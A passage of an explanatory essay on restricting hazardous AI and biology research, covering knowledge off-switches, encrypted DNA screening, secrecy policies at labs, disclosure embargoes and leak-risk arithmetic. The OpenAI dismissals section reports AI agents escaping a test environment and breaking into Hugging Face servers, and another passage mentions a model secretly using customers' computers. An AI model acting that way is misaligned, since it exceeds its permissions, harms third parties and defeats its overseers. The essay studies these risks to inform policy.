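A more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a module worked about as well as never training the model on that subject. In further tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, the gap between having a module on and having it off was wider in larger models.

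Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the model on about half a million tokens (pieces of words) from the removed subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. But the original training data had about 40 million tokens on each subject, so the simulated attacker had little more than 1% of the material. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more data to recover part of the ability, and Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all of the missing ability in their filtered protein models. GRAM is therefore safest when the model runs on a server, where users can't retrain it.

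GRAM is still experimental. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. The tests measured how well models predict text, not whether they can help someone do harm. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too closely tied to general knowledge to separate. For example, a model that understands cell biology well may be able to work out some of the virology its developer removed.

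### Checking a claim without seeing the evidence

Sometimes a researcher only needs to know whether a claim is true. Shevlane gives the example of a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. Cryptographers have a stricter version called a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

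Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, have different colours. Your friend hides them behind their back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them to you again. You say whether they were swapped, and you repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and you would be right all 20 times about once in a million attempts. When you are right every time, your friend is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

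Companies that make DNA have a related problem. Customers want to keep their orders private, and publishing a complete list of dangerous sequences would help attackers. SecureDNA, a free screening system for DNA manufacturers, compares the two in encrypted form:

1. The manufacturer's software turns each short stretch of an order into a number, h, raises it to a secret random power r, and sends out only the result, h^r.
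2. A group of servers, each holding part of a secret key k, together raise this to the power k and return h^(rk).
3. The manufacturer's software removes r, which leaves h^k, and sends this to a database that stores the dangerous sequences in the same form.
4. A match means that the order contains something on the list.

The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backwards to find the powers, so the order stays hidden from the servers and the list from the manufacturer. But changing one letter of a sequence produces a completely different code, so the list has to include likely variants. Someone who could submit unlimited orders could also learn which sequences pass, information much like the record of screening failures that the Paraphrase team withheld. The operator therefore has to limit and monitor the queries.

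AI researchers could use a simpler arrangement for the same purpose, in which a custodian runs a laboratory's new detector on a hidden set of dangerous examples and publishes only the score. Other laboratories could then learn, without seeing the examples, that the detector catches, say, 95% of them. The developers would not learn from the score why their detector missed the rest, so they might still need to see some of the examples to improve it.

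### What users can rebuild, and what they can't study

Each answer from a hosted tool reveals a little about it. With enough answers, a user can train another model to imitate the tool, a process called *distillation*. The only case in Anthropic's misuse report that involved its strongest models was a case of distillation. The copy may be worse than the original, but the original developer has no control over it. Limits on the number of requests slow distillation, but they also hinder defenders who need to scan a lot of code.

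A hosted tool may also reveal too little for safety researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI could test each other's models in 2025 through an ordinary interface, with some safeguards relaxed, because they were studying how the models behaved. Researchers who want to know how a model reaches an answer have to examine its internal workings. Maiwald and colleagues had to retrain their models to discover that filtering was easy to reverse, which a service that only answers questions would not have allowed.

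Shevlane suggests that outside researchers send such tests to the developer, which would run them and return the findings without releasing the weights. This would work for planned experiments, but exploratory research would be harder because researchers often don't know in advance what to look for. The developer would also see every experiment before it ran, including those designed to show that its safeguards fail.

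### Who counts as a defender?

Whoever runs the tool also decides who may use it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to the best models has become a competitive advantage in computer security, which gives AI companies a new kind of power over the industry. When reviewing applications, Anthropic considers whether a government might force an organisation to share its access, and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest tier, however skilled they are.

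In June 2026 the US government took over some of these decisions. Anthropic withdrew two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after unveiling them, because a government directive barred foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved. There were roughly 20 such customers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The same day, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, remained offline.

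The companies and some outside critics objected. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained of "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out" without a law or a settled process. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said almost nobody in the industry thought the action against Fable had a factual basis. The restrictions were temporary, and by August Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to business customers inside its scanning product.

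Shevlane argues that under structured access, governments could regulate these choices or developers could hand them to someone else. The June episode shows that giving the choices to a government does not by itself make them predictable or fair. Published criteria and a right of appeal, like those Bloomfield and colleagues propose for virus data, would help, especially for researchers whose work might embarrass the company or government that controls their access.

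## What does restricting results cost safety research?

Restricting a result also shuts out people who might have noticed a mistake. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Premise 4 requires the power to decide who meets whom, and the project's leaders had far more of that power than any AI company has. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between the project's sites without permission from General Leslie Groves, who ran it. Workers learned only what their jobs required and could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors.

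### Uranium in water

Scientists at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the atomic bomb. A plant at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated the uranium-235 it needed, and most people there did not know what the uranium was for. Richard Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, recalls that the plant's staff kept failing to measure the purity of their uranium correctly, even with instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see what they were doing. The Army objected at first because its policy was to keep information about Los Alamos in one place.

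Segrè was visiting the plant for another reason when he happened to see people wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said yes. The Army had reasoned that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of purified uranium and that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms, and slow neutrons are far better at splitting them. A much smaller amount in solution can therefore start a chain reaction and kill people nearby with radiation. Los Alamos scientists knew this, but nobody at Oak Ridge had asked them because nobody there knew there was a danger to ask about.

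Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain. The colonel in charge wanted him to give the staff instructions without telling them how neutrons work. Feynman replied that people could not follow rules they did not understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told. The colonel agreed. The engineers then set up small groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

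Feynman liked stories in which he came out well, and the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) warns in *Feynman and the Bomb* that his wartime anecdotes are a poor guide to what he did. Wellerstein compares this anecdote with an account by another historian, Peter Galison, who studied the declassified technical work. Galison's account supports the anecdote's main point. With uranium enriched to 50%, as little as 350 grams in water was dangerous unless something such as cadmium absorbed the neutrons. The Army had 20 kilograms in mind, about 57 times as much.

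The engineers knew more than Feynman's account suggests. They knew how much uranium-235 it took to start a chain reaction and had divided their waste among barrels so that each held less, but they did not know how much difference the water made. Teaching them also took much longer than one meeting, and Feynman went on answering their questions until September 1945. Seven months after Feynman's first visit, an officer made his own estimate for some storage tanks and suggested coating them with cadmium, but Feynman calculated that they did not need it. A list of rules would probably not have been enough, which fits premise 2. No accident occurred, though, and we cannot estimate from one near miss how often secrecy hides errors of this kind.

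Feynman also gives figures for how much secrecy slowed work at Los Alamos. Young soldiers there ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission for Feynman to tell them, they finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Feynman had also just replaced a manager who was neglecting the work, so telling the soldiers doesn't explain all of the increase. But the soldiers invented several of the improvements themselves, which they could hardly have done without understanding the task.

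Los Alamos was more open than the rest of the project. Its scientists rebelled against compartmentalization, and Oppenheimer insisted on weekly talks where they could discuss difficult problems. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, also worked there. The openness at Los Alamos probably contributed to this leak, though secrecy also harmed the project at the other site.

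Enforcement at Los Alamos was imperfect even with guards and censors. Feynman says that workmen cut a hole in the fence to save themselves a walk. He also says that after the war, a colleague kept copies of everything in nine filing cabinets to avoid trips to the guarded document vault. All nine had the same combination, which Feynman guessed. Wellerstein's caution applies to these stories, but it is easy to believe that people get round controls that slow down their work.

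AI companies cannot isolate their staff as the Manhattan Project did at Los Alamos. One former member of OpenAI's technical staff has described breakthroughs spreading informally, outside any schedule a manager could set. Restrictions therefore keep results from researchers at distant universities, but not from people who live near the companies and know the right colleagues.

### Safety work that stays inside companies

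In 2025, some people in AI safety began to worry about *safety hoarding*, in which companies withhold research that would make everyone's models safer. A company that publishes a problem with its model risks bad publicity and new regulation. If it publishes a solution, it may lose the chance to advertise its models as safer than its rivals'. But when a company withholds a safety method, other companies build more capable systems without it or spend months reinventing it.

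Evidence that companies hold back safety work comes mostly from people who have left them. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who was leaving OpenAI, said it had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on attempts to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

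The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival models. Researchers at Anthropic have described having more freedom to publish, though they still weigh how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

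These accounts are good evidence that commercial and reputational concerns affect what companies publish. They do not show how much safety work is missing, because nobody outside a company can count its unpublished results. All three companies have also published important safety research, including some unflattering to their own models. Much of the unpublished research probably stays that way for more ordinary reasons, because it adds little to earlier work or because the researchers have moved on to other projects.

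SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones. If a safety method were embargoed for six months, open models could already match the models it was designed for by the time it was published. But the six-month embargo applied to strategic papers in general, and it is unclear how many of them were about safety.

A better reason for companies to withhold some of this work is that it also makes AI more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer, partly to make AI behave as people want. It also made chatbots useful enough to sell, and the revenue paid for more powerful models. Research on *scalable oversight* aims to help people supervise AI on tasks too difficult for them to check, but a method that lets a supervisor catch more of a model's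 mistakes can also help train the model to make fewer. Publishing such work may help careless competitors as much as careful ones.

The commercial motive to hide research is also weaker for some kinds of safety work than for others. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't invent facts or waste their computing budget. They have little reason to pay more for a slightly lower chance of a worldwide catastrophe, because each would bear only a tiny share of the harm. A company therefore gains more by hiding research that makes its product more reliable than by hiding research that only prevents disasters. In practice the two kinds overlap, since a model that secretly uses a customer's computers for its own purposes would be both a nuisance to the customer and a warning of something worse.

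Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data, partly because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. This is direct evidence of the motive in a neighbouring industry. The comparison with AI is limited because regulators can keep an unsafe car off the road, which makes safety knowledge valuable in a way that it is not yet for most AI models.

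Restricting results can lead companies to duplicate each other's safety work. If five companies each need a detector that takes one researcher six months to build, sharing it saves 24 months of work. If two of the other four would still build their own to check the first, sharing saves only 12. Some duplication is valuable because separate teams may find different solutions, as the split groups did in Derex and Boyd's remedy game. A second team may also find errors in the first team's work. No company has published figures on how much safety work it has repeated unnecessarily, so this loss is inferred rather than measured.

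### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

*Conjecture*, an AI safety company in London, tried to write rules that would restrict only hazardous work. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the development of AGI, such as code or a theory that makes training faster. It excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. Every project has one of three levels:

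- **Secret:** only people on a written list may know about it.
- **Private:** members of named groups may know, including groups at other organisations.
- **Public:** anyone may know.

The *infohazard coordinator*, then the company's head, Connor Leahy, had access to every secret and private project. When a project began, the coordinator and the project's leader chose its level together. Anyone could ask for a project to start as a secret, and the coordinator had to accept unless there was a good reason to refuse. Any new project that might conceivably make AI more capable was supposed to start as a secret.

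A secret project could become private only if all its members and the coordinator agreed. Making a private project public required the agreement of all its members and the approval of a strong majority of trusted outside experts. Conjecture was still approaching possible experts when it published the policy. It advised against making public information private again, and allowed a move back to secret only for particularly sensitive material, because trying to restrict information again could draw attention to it.

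These rules make secrecy much easier to start than to end. Suppose a project has six members, and each independently has a 90% chance of favouring publication. All six will favour it only 53% of the time, before anybody consults the outside experts. This bias towards secrecy is sensible if a mistaken release could be catastrophic, as Conjecture believed, but it would be a poor way to treat a safety result that was private only because somebody was once unsure about it.

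Conjecture justified the lists with a calculation. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all keep them is 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%, and at 90%, to 4%. These percentages are illustrative, like the leak rates used earlier, and Conjecture did not say what period they covered. Because each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely, the policy restricts secrets even among colleagues who trust each other.

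The company also listed the drawbacks of secrecy. Colleagues who cannot see each other's projects may repeat them, and managers may fail to notice useless work. It said most ideas are "brain food", whose whole value comes from sharing them. It tried to reduce these problems by letting a project's members agree on a written list of facts they could discuss more widely. When two organisations worked together on a secret project, coordinators from both had access to it, so researchers had someone to ask when they were unsure what they could say.

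That last rule is useful for pairing, because two groups with compatible rules can talk more freely than groups that must guess what the other considers secret. Another rule makes learning harder. By default, people were to share secret and private information aloud and avoid writing it down where possible. Conversation leaves nothing for a thief to copy, but a newcomer then has to find someone who knows the information and has time to explain it. The policy makes knowledge that people could write down more like tacit knowledge.

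Conjecture said it would dismiss anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including senior managers. The coordinator decided whether a leak was deliberate, or the next in line did if the coordinator was under suspicion. People who knew the secret could see how the decision was made, and Conjecture said it might bring in outside reviewers if the coordinator was accused. It promised leniency for honest mistakes in the first months so that staff would report them quickly, and it planned to revise the rules every quarter.

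Conjecture's distinction between hazardous and embarrassing information is a good defence against the misuse of secrecy, but only if someone can check how it is applied. The coordinator knows every secret and also runs the company. If a result were both dangerous and damaging to the company's reputation, outsiders could not tell which concern had decided its level of secrecy.

### MIRI's secrecy by default

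In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, announced that it would keep most of its new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. One aim was to let researchers follow an idea without worrying at every step about whether it would be safe to publish.

In late 2020, MIRI said that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. This is weak evidence against secrecy, because the problem may have been too hard. But secrecy made the failure less useful to everyone else. Outsiders had seen too little of the work to suggest corrections while it was going on or to learn afterwards which approaches to avoid. When a failure stays secret, several other groups may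 each spend a year repeating it.

### Sharing among a few companies

Companies can avoid some of these problems by sharing information with each other that they withhold from the public. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their most advanced models, threats to those models, and worrying new capabilities. The emphasis was on risks to national security and public safety, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

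Like the consortium of DNA-screening developers, the six members can deal with a shared flaw together instead of learning about it one after another. The agreement also lowers the commercial risk of sharing, because a member can tell a rival's safety team about an embarrassing result without making it public.

The forum did not publish the full agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how the members enforce it or how much they have shared. The agreement could be an important way to share information or little more than good publicity. It also does not help people outside the member companies, including university researchers, independent evaluators and developers at other companies, unless a member chooses to tell them.

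Those people may not know what they are missing. Under Conjecture's rules, someone with no need to know should ideally not learn how many secret projects exist. A doctoral student could therefore spend two years on a problem that several companies solved long ago. In laser research, outsiders seem to have struggled without personal contact with experts, as Collins found no laboratory that had built a TEA laser from written sources alone. Secrecy plausibly keeps newcomers out of AI safety, but no one has measured how many give up or waste their time.

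A trusted intermediary could help by reading a company's unpublished safety work and deciding which parts are safe to pass on. It would need to understand the research well enough to notice when a safety method also makes models more capable. A company that disliked the intermediary's decisions could stop sending it work.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned what staff may tell outside evaluators. In July, the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

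The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had allegedly passed confidential material to an outside AI safety group. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups a week later, and that the company answered with an internal memo and a public statement.

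*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, gives OpenAI's account. The company said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not specify what the researchers had shared or which policies they had broken.

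The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information. Korbak said he was told only that he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, since he had been the technical point of contact for its investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

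In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they followed the working norms of the time. They fear that their former colleagues no longer know which conversations could get them fired. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in, and to preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models.

The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear, and the published evidence does not settle it. OpenAI may have found a serious breach that it cannot describe without revealing the same information, or it may have punished conduct that managers had previously accepted. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to see the written policy, the messages and what the company had allowed in similar cases. The need for confidentiality may have justified the dismissals, but it also makes this evidence hard to obtain.

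The letter's warning about frightened colleagues comes from three people with a stake in the dispute. Kokotajlo's similar complaint in 2024 makes it more credible, but he had also left the company. Neither account measures how many conversations stopped. Still, whichever side is right about these dismissals, the effect Korbak and colleagues describe is one you would expect when a penalty is severe and it is unclear what will trigger it.

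Most of what frightened people withhold may be harmless. Suppose that one in 100 things a safety researcher might tell an outside evaluator is hazardous, and that researchers always recognise it. If they are also nervous enough to withhold one in five of the harmless things, they withhold about 20 harmless things for every hazardous one, so about 95% of what they withhold is safe to share. That might include a remark that would let the evaluator spot a mistake, as Segrè did when he asked about the bottle.

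Clear permission to share would reduce this loss more than general encouragement to be open. Conjecture's lists of shareable facts are one way to give that permission, since a researcher can check a list before a meeting. But staff will rely on the list only if they expect their managers to honour it afterwards.

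## How could the settings be chosen for a particular result?

Besides listing what staff may share, somebody has to decide how many people hold a hazardous result, whom they meet and for how long. Most of these decisions correspond to settings in the model by Cencetti and colleagues. Nobody has chosen settings this way for real research, so the settings and numbers here are an untested illustration based on the earlier evidence.

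| Setting in the model | Decision about a hazardous result | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a bubble | How many people hold the result | Size mattered little in the simulation, but every extra holder makes a leak likelier |
| Modularity | How much contact holders have with outsiders | A file needs only one contact, however rare contact is |
| Length of a round | How long a visit lasts | Carriers recover during a long round, but holders do not |
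| Isolation | Suspending someone's access | Suspension does not remove what the person already knows |
| None | What people may say in a meeting | Nobody can pass on part of a virus |
| None | When the restriction ends | Every infection in the model ends after ten days |

Computer security already uses the two settings that the model lacks. The Openwall project runs private mailing lists that warn the makers of Linux and similar operating systems about flaws before the public hears of them. Under the rules in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, members may tell only colleagues who need the information to fix the flaw. They may not hint at the flaw to anyone else, even by sending customers an unexplained fix. The secrecy lasts at most 14 days.

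The effect of a time limit on secrecy depends on when it starts. Openwall counts from the first message to the list, whether or not anyone has a fix. The team that handles flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, starts counting only once a fix is ready. It then delays publication by up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, according to the Linux kernel's *Security bugs*. If a flaw could never be fixed, Openwall's rule would still require publication, but the kernel team's limit would never take effect. A laboratory with an unfixable hazard would do better to set a date by which someone must either justify keeping the restriction or lift it.

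Microsoft adjusted two of the settings after a suspected leak. It gives security companies early details of flaws in its products so that they can prepare defences. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that in July 2025, after investigating whether a leak had led to attacks on its SharePoint software, Microsoft limited this access for participants in countries that make them report flaws to the government, including China. Those companies now receive a general description without code that exploits the flaw, according to Windows Central. The change protects only details that Microsoft had not already shared with them.

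### Four ways to share one result

Suppose that an organisation has ten groups of 68 people, as in the simulation, and one group makes a dangerous discovery. Each person who knows the result leaks it at an assumed rate of 0.1% a year. The organisation could keep the result within the group, or it could also tell two named people from each of the other nine groups, so that 86 people know. It could also tell all 680 people, with or without a fix that makes the result harmless after 90 days.

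In the leak formula, risk depends on the number of holders multiplied by the time they hold the result, measured in person-years. Halving the time therefore reduces the risk as much as halving the number of holders.

| Who holds the result | Person-years | Chance of a leak at 0.1% a year | If everyone leaks ten times as often | If only visitors leak ten times as often | At 0.1%, if outsiders also find it once every two years |
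|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 68, for a year | 68 | 6.6% | 49% | 6.6% | 43% |
| The group and 18 visitors, for a year | 86 | 8.2% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| All 680, for a year | 680 | 49% | 99.9% | 49% | 69% |
| All 680, with a fix after 90 days | 168 | 15% | 81% | 15% | 25% |

The last column gives the chance that the result gets out by either route.

At the assumed rate, the 18 visitors add less than two percentage points to the risk, and every group gains two people who understand the danger and can help design its defences. Sending two also helps if a sceptical group wants to hear from more than one colleague before it changes its methods. But the visitors have to keep the result itself secret. If each told one colleague, the risk would rise to 9.9%, and if they told their whole groups, it would soon approach 49%.

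A leak rate ten times higher for everyone leaves the order of the arrangements the same, because it multiplies the expected number of leaks in each by ten. But it affects which arrangements are tolerable, since even a single group then has about a 50% chance of leaking within a year. An organisation that feared a rate this high would want five holders rather than 68.

The order does change if only the visitors leak more. Once they leak about five and a half times as often as the home group, inviting them is riskier than telling everybody and fixing the problem in 90 days. It is realistic to worry that visitors will leak more. The outsiders who reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model got in partly because one of them worked for a contractor, Fortune reported. Visitors may also have employers or governments that can demand what they know.

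Discovery by outsiders changes the order of the four options even more. If outsiders would find the result once every two years on average, telling everyone and fixing the problem after 90 days becomes the safest option, because the fix also protects against outsiders. That option is safer than the single group if outsiders would find the result about once every seven or eight years, or more often.

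Telling all 680 people has an advantage only because it produces a fix in 90 days. If the single group of 68 could do the same, its chance of a leak would be 1.7%. Leaving outsiders aside, telling everyone lowers the risk only if it brings the fix more than ten times sooner, because 680 people holding a result for 90 days is the same number of person-years as 68 people holding it for 900 days.

### A software flaw that a patch can fix

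For a flaw in the Linux kernel, existing rules set out who learns what. The finder tells the maintainers of the affected code everything, including how to trigger the flaw. Once the maintainers have accepted a fix, Openwall's members get a few days to prepare updates for their users. The public then gets a description detailed enough for others to repair the flaw. The finder can hold back any code that exploits it, but Openwall encourages publishing that code within 30 days of the description.

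Rotating pairs would only delay the update, by up to three months for the last group in a 90-day rotation.

Openness is better when other people are about to find the same flaw. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026), a Linux kernel maintainer says that different groups now report the same flaw within the few days it takes to get a fix accepted. Under the kernel's rules, people should therefore treat any flaw they found with AI as already public, but keep the method of triggering it private unless a maintainer asks for it.

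If outsiders find a given flaw once a month on average, the chance that someone will find it during a 14-day embargo is 37%. If they find it once a week, the chance is 86%. In the same 14 days, 680 insiders at the assumed rate would add a leak risk of only 2.6%, so an organisation in this position loses little by telling many more defenders. Another reason to tell more of them, according to the Linux kernel team, is that small closed groups tend to produce worse fixes because they test less and overlook legitimate uses of the code.

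Outsiders can end an embargo without using AI or breaking a promise. Hyunwoo Kim privately reported a kernel flaw called Dirty Frag on 30 April 2026, according to The Record. The flaw was due to stay secret until 12 May, but on 7 May another developer published a way to exploit it. Kim released a full account the same day, before all the patches were ready. According to iTNews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, the other developer had noticed the weakness in a public change to the code, did not know about the embargo, and said they had never entered into it.

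A reply in the kernel mailing-list thread *Documentation* also criticizes immediate publication, arguing that it draws a wide audience to a flaw that few people may have known about. That seems right for flaws that are hard to find, and a rule covering everything found with AI will expose some of those. Outsiders can't tell how many, because the kernel team has described its duplicates without publishing a count. Engineer Greg Dahlman, whom iTNews quotes, thinks the underlying problem is that AI has made flaws much easier to find but not equally easy to patch, which shorter embargoes will not fix.

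### A biological design that anyone could copy

Suppose an AI tool designs a virus more dangerous than any natural form, and no vaccine exists. The design takes a moment to copy and may stay dangerous for decades, so the number of holders matters more than any other setting. At the assumed rate, 68 holders have a 74% chance of leaking it within twenty years, compared with 9.5% for five holders.

Those five should probably learn everything, and most other people nothing. Vaccine researchers could run their analyses in the kind of secure environment that Bloomfield and colleagues propose. DNA suppliers could screen orders against an encrypted version of the design. Even the news that such a virus is possible might help an attacker, so the people who know about it would need a stricter rule about conversation than someone who finds a software flaw does.

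Pairing the groups that hold the design with other groups would not help, because no fix arrives between rounds and a shared file could reach all ten groups in 40 days. Groups that have never seen the design could still pair up to learn general methods, such as developing vaccines against a whole family of viruses.

Suspending access works better here than for knowledge in someone's head, because users of the secure environment never have the file. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest watching for warning signs, such as a burst of downloads in the week before a researcher leaves a job. They would also plant decoys, such as a protein structure that could not fold, so that anyone who opens one reveals that something is wrong. They acknowledge that nobody yet has good records of normal use, so honest researchers will set off false alarms, and that a badly made decoy could end up in real research.

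Openness is the better choice if a closely related virus starts a serious outbreak, which is when Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their own restrictions. It is also better if the design adds nothing to what people can already do with public tools, because restricting it would then only hinder defenders.

### A laboratory skill that takes months to learn

To control the spread of a skill, the most important setting is the length of visits, and the best length depends on what the visitors need to learn. Short visits let groups discuss safety results without teaching the technique, since one visit was often not enough even for physicists who wanted to learn to build a TEA laser. Because short visits add up, the limit should apply to a visitor's total time over the year with everyone who has the skill.

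Suppliers need only a warning about what to look for in orders. Partner groups can learn what the skill makes possible and how to recognise somebody trying to acquire it. A few successors have to learn the skill itself at the bench, or the group will lose it when its experts retire.

If the safety work itself depends on the skill, as vaccine testing can, long visits are unavoidable. If the groups rotate partners every six months, all ten could have the skill within two years. A single lasting partnership between two vetted groups would keep the concentrated contact that makes pairing useful, giving both groups the practice they need without spreading the skill to the other eight.

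The leak formula fits this case badly, because a skill that takes months of practice can't be leaked in an email. The organisation should instead track who trains whom and where trained people go next. It should also review the restriction every few months, in case AI has made the skill easier to copy.

Openness is better for established techniques that people can learn without a teacher, as many novices did in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Separating laboratories that use these techniques mostly slows the honest ones, and controlling materials and equipment does more good. Anyone who handles dangerous material also needs to know why it is dangerous, as the engineers at Oak Ridge needed to.

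### Unknown rates and uncertain labels

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows the leak rate. Grimes's historical estimates differ by a factor of 60, and he deliberately left out exposure by outsiders. An organisation can still choose an arrangement that is acceptable over a wide range of rates, and one with five holders is acceptable over a wider range than one with 68. For visitors, it can ask whether they are likely to leak more than five or six times as often as its own staff, which is easier to judge than how often either group leaks. But some decisions will depend on the rate itself, and the formula cannot settle those.

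The group with the result may also be unable to judge how dangerous it is. Marshall and colleagues call the lack of a clear definition of hazardous information a major challenge, even for specialists in biology. In computer security, most reports sent to the kernel's security team turn out to be ordinary bugs that the sender mistook for security flaws. Bloomfield and colleagues say that research committees regularly have to judge studies far outside their members' expertise.

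A small standing panel of specialists could advise several organisations. Consulting the panel makes its members holders of the result, but this adds little risk if the group is already large. Five reviewers would raise the yearly risk for a group of 68 from 6.6% to 7.0%, but would double it for a group of five, from 0.5% to 1.0%. The group could first describe the result in general terms and give details only if the panel needs them. This works less well for an idea hazard, because the general description may be the dangerous part.

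### Many holders, one rash decision

The leak formula covers carelessness and betrayal, but another danger remains even if every holder is careful and means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a discovery. Each publishes if they personally think it would do more good than harm. Since one publication is enough, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the more likely that person is to be badly mistaken. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*.

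In their model, publishing has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, the chance that one person wrongly favours publication is

p = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that at least one of N people does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that errors follow a normal distribution and that V is one standard deviation below zero. One person then has a 16% chance of mistakenly publishing. With four people, the chance that somebody publishes is about 50%. If the leaders of ten paired groups all knew a dangerous result and each could decide to release it, the chance of release would be 82%, even with no leaks. The model assumes that people err independently. Colleagues who have read the same papers and talked to each other would make more similar mistakes, which weakens the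 effect.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can pool their reasoning, though the discussion may itself reveal the hazard. They can demand stronger evidence before acting, and more of it when more people could act. They can also accept a group decision. With five people and the same assumptions, the chance of a mistaken release is 58% if each acts alone and about 3% if they follow a majority vote.

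Requiring everyone to agree before publication has the opposite fault, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. Conjecture's policy let any project member block publication, so it is vulnerable to this fault. A majority vote guards against both faults.

Voting can block useful disclosures, a drawback that Bostrom and colleagues discuss. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and a vote among people with access to them would presumably have gone against him. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, cites their admission that history does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful acts of defiance may be easier to remember than harmful ones. For hazardous research, a reasonable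 compromise would be to require a vote before a dangerous method is released, but let anybody report misconduct to an outside overseer. A whistleblower can usually show that a laboratory is being reckless without publishing the method.

### The people who decide

Whoever chooses which people receive the dangerous research gains power over colleagues and competitors. Openwall limits this power by publishing its entry criteria and discussing new applications in public, although what members receive is secret. Applicants need at least a year's record of fixing flaws promptly, and someone established in the community has to vouch for them. An AI laboratory could copy this process for visitors and add the deadlines and appeals that Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

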